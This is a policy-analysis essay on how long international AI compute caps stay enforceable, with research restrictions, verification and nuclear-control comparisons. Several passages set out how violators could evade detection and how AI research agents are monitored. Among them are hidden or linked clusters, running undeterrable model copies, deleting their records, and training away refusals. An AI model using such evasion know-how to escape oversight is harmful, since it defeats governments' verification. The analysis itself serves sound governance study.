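They suggest that export controls could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside AI servers. Restrictions on the connections between sites look less promising, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes researchers who find their usefulness "increasingly questionable". It also cites a broader objection from Mueller, a critic who says that governing AI through compute is unrealistic because it would require total control of the world's distributed computing. Advocates of a cap can answer that they want to control only specialised AI chips, which are far fewer and come from a handful of factories. That answer works only while a dangerous system needs such chips.

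Harack and colleagues make the cautious assumption that dispersed training will become almost as efficient as training in one place, and conclude that rules must cover small data centres as well as large ones. This supports a low registration limit like MIRI's, even though that limit is far below the size that satellites can reliably detect. How low the limit should be depends partly on how much computing power someone could assemble from small clusters and consumer graphics cards. Kryś and colleagues call for a precise estimate of that amount but don't provide one.

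## Estimates of when a cap stops working

A government that wants to know how long its cap will stay enforceable needs four numbers. R is the training compute a dangerous system would need today, and U is the largest training run that could escape detection today. Each year, better methods divide R by a factor g, and better hardware multiplies U by a factor h. After t years, the dangerous system needs R/g^t FLOP, and a hidden site can supply U × h^t. The two amounts are equal when (g × h)^t = R/U, so the cap stops working after T years, where

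T = ln(R/U) / ln(g × h)

and ln is the natural logarithm. T is the date when a violator could start a successful run. If the run takes a year, the dangerous system appears a year later.

### A worked example

Suppose R is 10^28 FLOP, which a million H100s would perform in about four months. Estimates of how little compute a dangerous system might need range from far below this to far above it. Suppose also that a hidden site trains for one year, that an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second and a gaming card performs a tenth as many, and that hardware doesn't improve (h = 1).

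The table gives T in years for four values of g. Published estimates of g range from about 1.6 to 60. The value 1.2 represents a very successful restriction on research, and nobody has measured a rate that low.

| Largest site that escapes detection | U in FLOP | g = 60 | g = 3 | g = 1.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10^27 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 × 10^26 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 19 |
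| 16 H100s | 5 × 10^23 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 21 | 54 |
| One gaming card | 3 × 10^21 | 3.7 | 14 | 32 | 82 |

The row for 10,000 H100s represents what satellites can reliably find when nobody is hiding a site. The row above it represents a state project that hides one. The 16-chip row assumes inspectors find every cluster above the registration limit in MIRI's draft. The last row assumes inspectors control every specialised AI chip, so a violator has only a gaming card.

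The cap doesn't appear in the formula, but it sets a second deadline. Once R falls to the cap, a dangerous run becomes lawful unless governments lower the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with caps between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. At g = 3, R falls from 10^28 to 10^27 FLOP in 2.1 years and to 10^24 in 8.4 years. If inspectors can find only sites above 10,000 H100s, a cap of 10^24 FLOP becomes unenforceable after 3.1 years, about five years before R reaches it, so a government that checked only whether its cap was still low enough would not notice that it could no longer enforce it.

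### Which inputs matter most

Slowing research lengthens every interval in the table by the same proportion. If g drops from 3 to 1.7, roughly its square root, all the intervals double. For a given g, better detection instead adds a fixed number of years. If inspectors become able to find sites a tenth as large, they gain two years at g = 3, 13 years at g = 1.2, and seven months at g = 60. Money spent on detection therefore adds much more time if governments also slow research.

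The next table shows how other changes affect the 16-chip row.

| Change | T at g = 3 | T at g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 years | 54 years |
| Inspectors miss sites of up to 160 chips | 6.9 years | 42 years |
| Hidden hardware improves by 30% a year (h = 1.3) | 7.3 years | 22 years |
| One discovery makes training 100 times as efficient | 4.8 years | 29 years |
| Both the hardware growth and the discovery | 3.9 years | 12 years |

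Hardware growth has little effect on how long a cap lasts when research is fast, but it cuts that time by more than half when research is slow. Even with no research progress (g = 1), hardware growth of 30% a year would close the gap in 38 years. A research ban therefore can't preserve a cap for generations unless governments also limit the hardware available to violators.

The right value of h depends on how inspectors look for sites. If they use satellites and electricity records, h is the yearly growth factor for computation per watt, about 1.6. With g = 1.2, this shortens the estimate in the row for 10,000 H100s from 19 years to about five. If inspectors instead rely on a registration limit set in H100-equivalents, a better chip counts as several older ones, so h stays at 1 for as long as they can enforce that limit.

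A discovery that brings a hundredfold gain has the same effect as learning that R was a hundred times too high. Either one brings the cap's failure forward by 4.2 years at g = 3 and by 25 years at g = 1.2. If the remaining gap is smaller than a hundredfold, the cap fails immediately. An error of that size in R is quite possible because people know so little about superintelligence.

The value of g also has to reflect the methods violators can use, which may be better than those the law permits. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an international body could ban the use of some of the algorithms that companies publish. Forethought's critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, points out that a violator could adopt all the banned methods almost immediately. Lawful models might improve slowly for years while the compute a violator needed kept falling.

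Forethought suggests that lawful developers should favour algorithms that help only very large runs, and design their software to run badly on the kinds of hardware a hidden project would have. Both measures would lower g for violators without stopping all progress. However, some methods that save the most compute at large scale also help at the scale of a hidden site, so governments would have to test each method.

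Countries outside an agreement could also keep g high. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that American export controls on AI hardware probably won't slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough chips for algorithmic research.

### Published durations

Few researchers have estimated when a cap would fail, and the durations they give measure different things. The shortest comes from Barnett, who thinks governments would probably need research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than "a few months". Only one cell in the first table is that short. His figure describes AI progress, which can continue under a fixed cap even if inspectors find every hidden site. It is a reason to restrict research early, but it doesn't imply that detection fails within months.

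Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That estimate is for an open competitor reaching the current frontier, so it is of little use for judging hidden sites. Scher and colleagues want the agreement they propose to be able to last for decades. With R at 10^28, a cap lasts 30 years in the 16-chip row only if methods and hidden hardware together improve by no more than 39% a year. In the 10,000-H100 row, the limit is 12%.

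The AI Futures Project has the most specific forecast. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The forecasters expect the United States and China to locate 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to develop military AI, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (in which AI systems rapidly develop better ones) and gain a decisive advantage.

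By a rough calculation, the hidden chips are about a 67th of the original total. If the project at first needed as much computing power as all the original chips together, the hidden chips would take ten years to become sufficient, as forecast, only if that requirement fell about 1.5-fold a year. If it fell threefold a year, they would be sufficient in less than four years. The forecast is plausible if Plan A's limits on software also hold for the hidden project, but Forethought's critique casts doubt on that assumption.

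Alexander describes a different failure that would come later. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on "academic-grade hardware", he thinks the two countries can no longer rely on an agreement that works without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He wants them to get what they need from the deal before "a few decades are up". The 16-chip cluster is roughly academic-grade, and the first table lists it at 21 years for g = 1.6 but only nine for g = 3, so his estimate of a few decades also depends on unusually slow progress. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

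Distributed training could also make a cap unenforceable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, inspectors' ability to physically detect the largest training runs "could erode within a decade". In the formula, linking sites raises U. A violator who could combine 100 undetected sites without losing efficiency would gain as much as from a hundredfold discovery, which is 4.2 years at g = 3. Real networks would lose some efficiency, so the gain would be smaller.

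For a gaming card, the estimate at g = 3 is 14 years, which is within the 10 to 15 years that critics of a lasting cap expect before home machines become a problem. Even at g = 1.2, the estimate is 82 years, which is shorter than the century that optimists expect.

### Why there may be no warning

A cap stops working without any visible sign. Nobody knows R, because the cap is meant to prevent anyone from building the system. U describes sites that inspectors fail to find, and estimates of g come from models whose developers disclosed them. If inspectors find no hidden sites for a year, that could mean either that nobody is running one or that the search has stopped working.

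Scher and colleagues think that progress of exactly threefold a year would give "plenty of warning signs" that the agreement was becoming unstable, whereas a major innovation might give very little warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run. Inspectors therefore can't count on a long construction period to warn them, as they might with a new data centre. Barnett advises governments not to wait for a clear signal.

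A regulator enforcing a cap could reduce the uncertainty by testing the best new model trained with 10^22 FLOP each year. A sharp rise in capabilities would suggest that small hidden sites had become more dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks its estimate of algorithmic progress partly in the same way, by comparing models from different years with the same compute budget.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a way to express such a rise as a saving in compute. It uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope was about the same in both although their algorithms differed. If a new model handles longer tasks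 than its compute would predict, the regulator can estimate how much more compute an older method would have needed to match it. The paper uses this relationship to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, which would shorten the time in the 16-chip row from nine years to just under eight.

Both indicators depend on lawful models, which are less informative under a strict agreement. If declared runs may use only older methods, as MIRI expects under its draft, the measured value of g could fall to almost 1 while secret research continued. A government laboratory could test new methods, but it would be doing the research that the agreement restricts, and someone might steal the results.

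U is easier to investigate. Governments could set up test clusters of known sizes and see which ones inspectors find without being told where to look. This would be better evidence than the four small data centres behind the current estimate, though a determined state might hide a site more skilfully than the testers. Governments could also count the chips they can't trace. Barnett wants developers to report their hardware stockpiles. He also notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though most AI chips are in American data centres.

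Barnett also wants governments to pay particular attention to the automation of AI research, which would make past values of g poor predictors of future ones. He suggests that the United States and China share updates on their developers' internal capabilities, because each government might otherwise learn of such a change only after the other's companies had exploited it.

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. In the row for 10,000 H100s, at g = 3, the cap would stop working before metering chips became common, even if a government started work on them on the first day of the cap. These chips need at least five and a half years to become common.

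Governments could instead leave a margin of error. To allow for a hundredfold surprise in either training methods or the estimate of R, they would have to end or replace the cap while R was still at least 100 times U. In the 16-chip row, at g = 3, that deadline comes after 4.8 years instead of nine. In the row for 10,000 H100s, R starts at only 32 times U, so a cap that relied on satellites would lack this margin from the beginning.

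## Whether AI research can be restricted

Slowing AI research keeps a compute cap enforceable longer than improving detection does, but hardware limits slow research dramatically only if they are very tight. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* therefore suggests combining hardware limits with legal limits on the research itself.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that a worldwide halt to AI chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades even if governments did not restrict research, because the necessary hardware may not exist yet. That seems optimistic, because if the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year, it would drop about 59,000-fold in ten years, and existing chips might well be enough. The paper's other measures include banning particular lines of research and monitoring researchers' computers.

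### What the MIRI draft would restrict

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify. Their draft lists four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute thresholds
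- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions could also cover approaches other than today's neural networks, such as AI modelled on the brain, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect such approaches to need far less computation, so a compute cap would do little to stop them.

An international Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, and would set up secure channels for anyone who accidentally made a forbidden discovery. The draft leaves penalties to each country, and Scher thinks they could include prison.

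Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

### Where the line would fall

The legality of a project would depend on what its results made possible, which researchers often can't predict. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer mainly on translation, a seemingly specific application, but the architecture became the basis of today's general-purpose models. A faster way to train a protein model may work equally well for a chatbot.

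Alignment research raises the same difficulty. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety work, and it also made chatbots commercially useful. A halt is supposed to give alignment researchers time, so a ban that stopped their experiments would defeat part of the halt's purpose. Officials could allow the experiments under monitoring, but they would still have to judge whether a technique mainly made models safer or more capable.

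The restrictions on chip research would affect ordinary computing most. Phones and games consoles benefit from many of the same manufacturing advances as AI chips, and the draft could later cover research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI will be negligible but accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

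A narrow ban on AI research is easier to justify, but a developer could evade it by presenting a general method as a tool for drug discovery. Scher's study of verification doesn't define which research such a ban would cover. That gap matters because inspectors could verify compliance with a ban on all new training much more easily than with a ban on training that uses significantly better methods.

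### How many people could do the work

Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the tens of thousands. The figure depends heavily on whom governments count.

| Group | Approximate number, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
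| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

To estimate the size of the second group, Scher and colleagues counted the contributors named in six companies' publications about their models. They found 2,708 people, and also allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. The first group may be smaller. David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

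Governments could plausibly keep track of a few thousand people, most of whom would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the total effort spent on it to 1–10% of its former level, because researchers would avoid the risk and stigma and investors would withdraw their money. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

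Suppose restrictions cut research effort by 90%. If progress slowed in proportion, the compute requirement would fall 1.12-fold a year instead of threefold. A cap that would otherwise last nine years, as in the earlier example of a hidden 16-chip cluster, would then last about 90. But the remaining researchers might concentrate on the best ideas, so progress might slow less. If it slowed only with the square root of effort, the requirement would fall 1.4-fold a year and the cap would last about 28 years. Both estimates assume that hidden hardware doesn't improve.

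The effect would also depend on who carried on, which the guess does not cover. One per cent of 30,000 researchers is 300 people, about the number who may be critical to the field today. If they were mostly isolated enthusiasts, they would probably achieve little, but a government could assemble a much more capable group of the same size.

### How inspectors could check

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known and generally law-abiding organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and rogue academics with few resources. He lists 28 mechanisms for countering them, divided into four groups. Some of the mechanisms, such as training researchers in the rules, support compliance without verifying it.

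| Target | Number of mechanisms | Most promising | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | A project may involve few people and chips |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review | Inspectors must know that they are seeing all the code |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new methods in training runs | Hidden chips escape the checks |
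| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing models that can automate AI research | Tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability |

To help uncover covert projects, governments could offer informants anonymity, money and asylum for their families. The American programme for reporting securities fraud has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would also cancel any contract that forbids employees to report violations. Intelligence agencies could watch for suspicious hiring and chip rentals. Investigators with a warrant could search for notes and experimental records, which researchers need for their own work.

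A declared organisation can't hide its existence, so inspectors could examine its work directly. An AI program could read the organisation's code, experiment logs and documents and report only signs of a violation, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure no work bypassed the program and that the organisation couldn't trick it. Full-time auditors on site could help. Organisations might also have to register research plans in advance. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for deliberate violators to claim ignorance.

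Inspectors could check whether training runs on declared chips used any method that wasn't already known. This would help against someone who develops a method on a small hidden cluster and then needs a larger one to exploit it, because the largest clusters would all be monitored. It would not help if the hidden cluster were large enough for the final run.

The last group is meant to keep dangerous models and methods from existing or spreading. For example, a rule might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. Companies could also guard their unpublished methods, which might keep outsiders several months behind. However, a valuable method is often small enough for an employee to remember.

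Scher warns that governments could use many of these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is high for software that records everything a scientist does at work and low for a whistleblower channel.

### Secret state programmes

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because researchers can use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate new ones. Barnett adds that states unwilling to open military data centres to inspectors may also refuse access to classified research. Even a state with no secret programme would struggle to prove to its rivals that it had none.

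MIRI's draft allows inspections of suspected sites, but only if every member of its Executive Council agrees. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The host would also have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site during that time, but they couldn't stop staff from deleting files. Scher cites a stronger precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets a state demand a short-notice inspection that the host may not refuse, though no state has ever done so.

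The shortage of experts helps more. Barnett thinks other countries might notice if a government recruited many leading researchers and they disappeared from public view. Someone inside might also talk. If each of a project's 150 staff had a 1% chance per year of informing, as assumed earlier, the project would have a 78% chance of exposure within a year. If surveillance and threats to staff members' families reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the project's chance of exposure would fall to 14%.

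### Theory and publication

A theorist working with pen and paper needs no chips and perhaps no colleagues. Scher expects that if rogue academics make any progress, it will be slow, with help from many others, or through a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a search for such an approach might involve only a few people with ordinary computers. Intelligence agencies would have little evidence of such a search to look for.

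A theory becomes dangerous only when someone builds a system from it, and building it requires a computer. For most ideas, this gives inspectors another chance to intervene, but that chance is much smaller if the theory describes something like the brain-like learner that Byrnes expects to be trainable on a single gaming card.

Restrictions on publication could still slow theorists by leaving them fewer results to build on. To prevent evasion across borders, MIRI's draft would make each country responsible for any part of a project on its territory. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to act. But a researcher could move to a country outside the agreement and publish from there, and readers everywhere could copy the work.

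Scher notes that ideologically motivated violators may publish their results and so reveal themselves. Punishing them wouldn't make the results secret again. Suppose restrictions had slowed the fall in the compute requirement to 1.2-fold a year. A published method that made training ten times as efficient would then bring the cap's failure forward by about 13 years. Inspectors could keep the method off declared chips, but hidden developers could still use it.

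### Free-speech law

Publishing a theory is also the part of research that American law protects most strongly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how courts might treat a law that classified AI research as secret. They think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers training algorithms, because people write, discuss and teach them, but probably doesn't cover a model's parameters, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech, though a lower court sided with a researcher in a 1990s dispute over encryption.

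Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. The government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified Defense Department study. For nuclear research, the government could point to a weapon that had worked. There has been no comparable demonstration that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and most papers on training efficiency would contribute only a little to one.

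A licensing system has a better chance in court. It needs clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and the government must justify each refusal. Courts are more lenient when a rule doesn't depend on what someone is saying, but they may accept one that does for national security reasons. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, although the government hadn't shown that the groups were about to attack the United States.

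MIRI's proposal would allow controlled research under supervision, which resembles licensing an activity. Its ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium on AI development could also come close to a prior restraint if courts treated development as speech.

Mark and Scher find that no American agency has the authority to restrict AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law. Under ordinary procedures, two government reviews and a public consultation could then take up to eight months for each significant new rule. If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, it would halve in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and existing exceptions for military affairs and emergencies might also apply.

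Prosecution would also be difficult because a public trial can reveal the secret that the law protects. For this reason, American officials often handle leaks of classified information through internal discipline. If American courts struck down the restrictions, China would have to decide whether to keep restricting its own researchers.

### When the researchers are machines

AI systems already do much of the research at some leading companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the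 company's main internal platform at any one time.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast the research advances. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks could raise that figure, and slow experiments could lower it. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would hold back automated research. So the measurements aren't evidence of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

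Anthropic also says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area it measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is still a strong reason to expect more automation, even if the exact numbers are unreliable.

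The date when AI systems can replace expert researchers may matter more to a halt than the current speed of research. Scher points out that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until then, and only compute afterwards. Instead of recruiting 150 people and keeping them quiet, a government could then run as many copies of a model as its chips allowed. With only five human staff, its yearly risk of exposure would drop from 78% to 5%. A rogue academic could also have a team of AI assistants that work without rest. The threat of prison would not deter the copies, and their owner could delete any records they kept.

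Developers can train models to refuse forbidden research, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes. That may work while the developer controls the model, but someone with a copy of its parameters can train the refusal away.

AI systems running on declared chips are easier to supervise than people. Scher thinks monitoring them intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections, since reading everything a human scientist writes seriously invades that person's privacy. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would currently give an AI system speech rights of its own. Anthropic says an automatic monitor already checks every action by its research agents before the action takes effect. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people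 examine about 50 of the most serious cases.

A company could add forbidden research to what such a monitor looks for, but Scher expects it to be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the monitor covers everything. The monitoring would also affect people, because they write the instructions that AI systems follow. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use AI to create, so a government that read all of it could face a court challenge.

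No monitor can supervise a model running on chips that inspectors haven't found. Scher would therefore first try to prevent anyone from developing a model that can automate AI research. Leading companies are now trying to build one. If a company succeeds before an agreement begins, governments would have to rely on it to keep the model secure, and Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

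## What nuclear controls show

Since 1945, governments have tried to keep more countries from building atomic bombs. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Some advocates of a lasting compute cap find this record encouraging, because nuclear weapons have stayed rare even though much of the physics soon became public and knowledge of how to build them has spread. Whether AI could follow the same path depends on what kept the number of nuclear powers low.

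### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts used the term "Nth country" for whichever state might get the bomb next. In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out to learn whether such a state could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records.

The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use any published source and had unclassified technical support, including computers. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from even a raised eyebrow that they were on the wrong track.

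The physicists could have designed a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima more quickly, but they chose implosion, in which explosives compress a plutonium core, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. They finished their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The device was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it.

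Nobody built the design, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the designers' confidence, though redactions hide most of their reasons. Frank didn't think just any three physicists could have succeeded. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he believed practical understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The three physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

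Like AI developers catching up with an existing model, they had one advantage over the pioneers, which was knowing that it could be done.

### Why a design was not enough

The laboratory also estimated that plutonium would be the Nth country's main expense. To make five to ten weapons a year, the country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff.

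A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two common choices are plutonium, which is made in reactors, and uranium-235. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, so a weapons programme has to enrich it by removing most of the heavier uranium-238. Producing either material takes time and large facilities.

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values.

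| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and compare the result with the operator's accounts, but this takes a lot of work. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year. Divided among the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, that time would allow about half a day to a day and a half at each site.

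Accounting also depends on inspectors' continued access. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is about ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran had still not let inspectors back into those sites by November 2026. The agency can no longer establish how much of the material there is or where it is. Losing access can quickly make a precise inventory uncertain, though it isn't evidence that Iran has diverted any material.

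### How enrichment plants shrank

Uranium enrichment was once almost impossible to hide. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The wartime effort at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

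The gas centrifuge made this possible. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, and it passes the lighter gas on to the next machine. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 such stages to reach weapons grade. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for the older gaseous-diffusion plants. It is indistinguishable from other buildings in infrared images, and it leaks so little gas that inspectors would have to be within a few kilometres to detect any.

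*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials. Its evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty built their plants without outside help.

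The United States saw early that gas centrifuges could help more countries build nuclear weapons. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a February 1960 study which estimated that an industrial country could produce weapons-grade uranium in about five years, and that a non-industrial country could do so in about eight with help. Over the next year, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying".

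By then, important work was already public. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped develop a reliable centrifuge while a prisoner in the Soviet Union and then reproduced it at the University of Virginia. His unclassified report on it came out in July 1960. Australia later started a centrifuge programme with two engineers and had no more than six researchers on it for the first three years.

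Secrecy still restricted the better designs for a while. About 15 years after the agreement, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took them home to Pakistan. His organisation also needed equipment, which it bought through secret networks. It later sold centrifuge parts and designs to other countries, including Iran and Libya. Iran's programme remained secret for more than 15 years, until non-government sources revealed it in 2002.

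### Laser enrichment

Lasers might make enriching uranium even easier. A precisely tuned laser can excite uranium-235 atoms while leaving uranium-238 almost unaffected, which makes the two easier to separate. Scientists have studied the idea since the 1970s, often openly, but no radically cheaper method has emerged. The best-known approach seems to cost about as much as centrifuges and to need equally specialised parts.

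Some optimists about a lasting cap on AI say that nuclear controls curbed research into cheaper ways of making bombs. Laser enrichment is weak evidence for this. Authorities would probably intervene if someone tried to build a machine that could produce kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, but researchers can generally develop and publish new lasers without anyone asking about weapons. Cheap laser enrichment may simply be very difficult, or few people may have tried it because there is little legal profit in it. By contrast, a company that halves the cost of training an AI model saves money immediately.

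Even if laser enrichment became cheap, some physical controls would remain, because anyone using it would still need uranium. But someone who finds a way to train AI with less compute needs only chips and electricity, and may already have enough of both.

### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

American law protects nuclear secrets more strictly than most other secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material is Restricted Data unless the government declassifies it. Officials don't have to classify it first, so lawyers call it "born classified". Dobson and Selden worked from public sources, but their design was secret as soon as they wrote it down. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of published works they consulted.

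The main court test came in 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and the judge issued an injunction. He thought the danger was serious enough to justify a prior restraint, which the Supreme Court had refused to allow for the Pentagon Papers in 1971.

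The injunction lasted about six months. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government can suppress an idea that a private citizen has worked out from public sources.

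The case over Morland's hydrogen bomb article offers some support for restricting AI research, because a judge was willing to block publication. But the order failed once a second person published similar information. A ban on publishing an AI training method would face the same difficulty, and many more people could rediscover the method. Hydrogen bombs remained rare after the article appeared because its readers still lacked the materials and engineering to build one, but anyone with enough chips could use a published training method the same day.

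### Capability without weapons

If basic centrifuges are within reach of most states, denying states the technology can't fully explain why so few have nuclear weapons. In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not build a bomb. He thinks they valued good relations with the United States and other countries more than a weapon they had little need for. He wants governments to pay more attention to the security fears and desire for prestige that lead states to seek nuclear weapons.

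Jenkins gives similar credit to the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members benefit from knowing that their neighbours are also forgoing nuclear weapons. He counts only nine members suspected of secret nuclear work after joining and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up by choice or persuasion. That is too generous, because North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, the vast majority of members have never tried to build a weapon.

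Kemp's evidence is strong on what states can do, but less complete on why they refrain. A government that gave up at the start because it couldn't buy equipment would have no centrifuge programme for him to study, so his sample may understate how many states the controls discouraged. He accepts that controls can make things worse for badly organised programmes, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he also thinks they limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges.

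Political restraint and technical controls also support each other. A country can give up nuclear weapons more safely if inspectors would probably notice a neighbour building them. Export controls slow a secret programme, giving diplomats more time to find it and offer its leaders an alternative. Kemp is probably right that motives now matter more than access to basic technology, but the same restraint might not have developed without controls.

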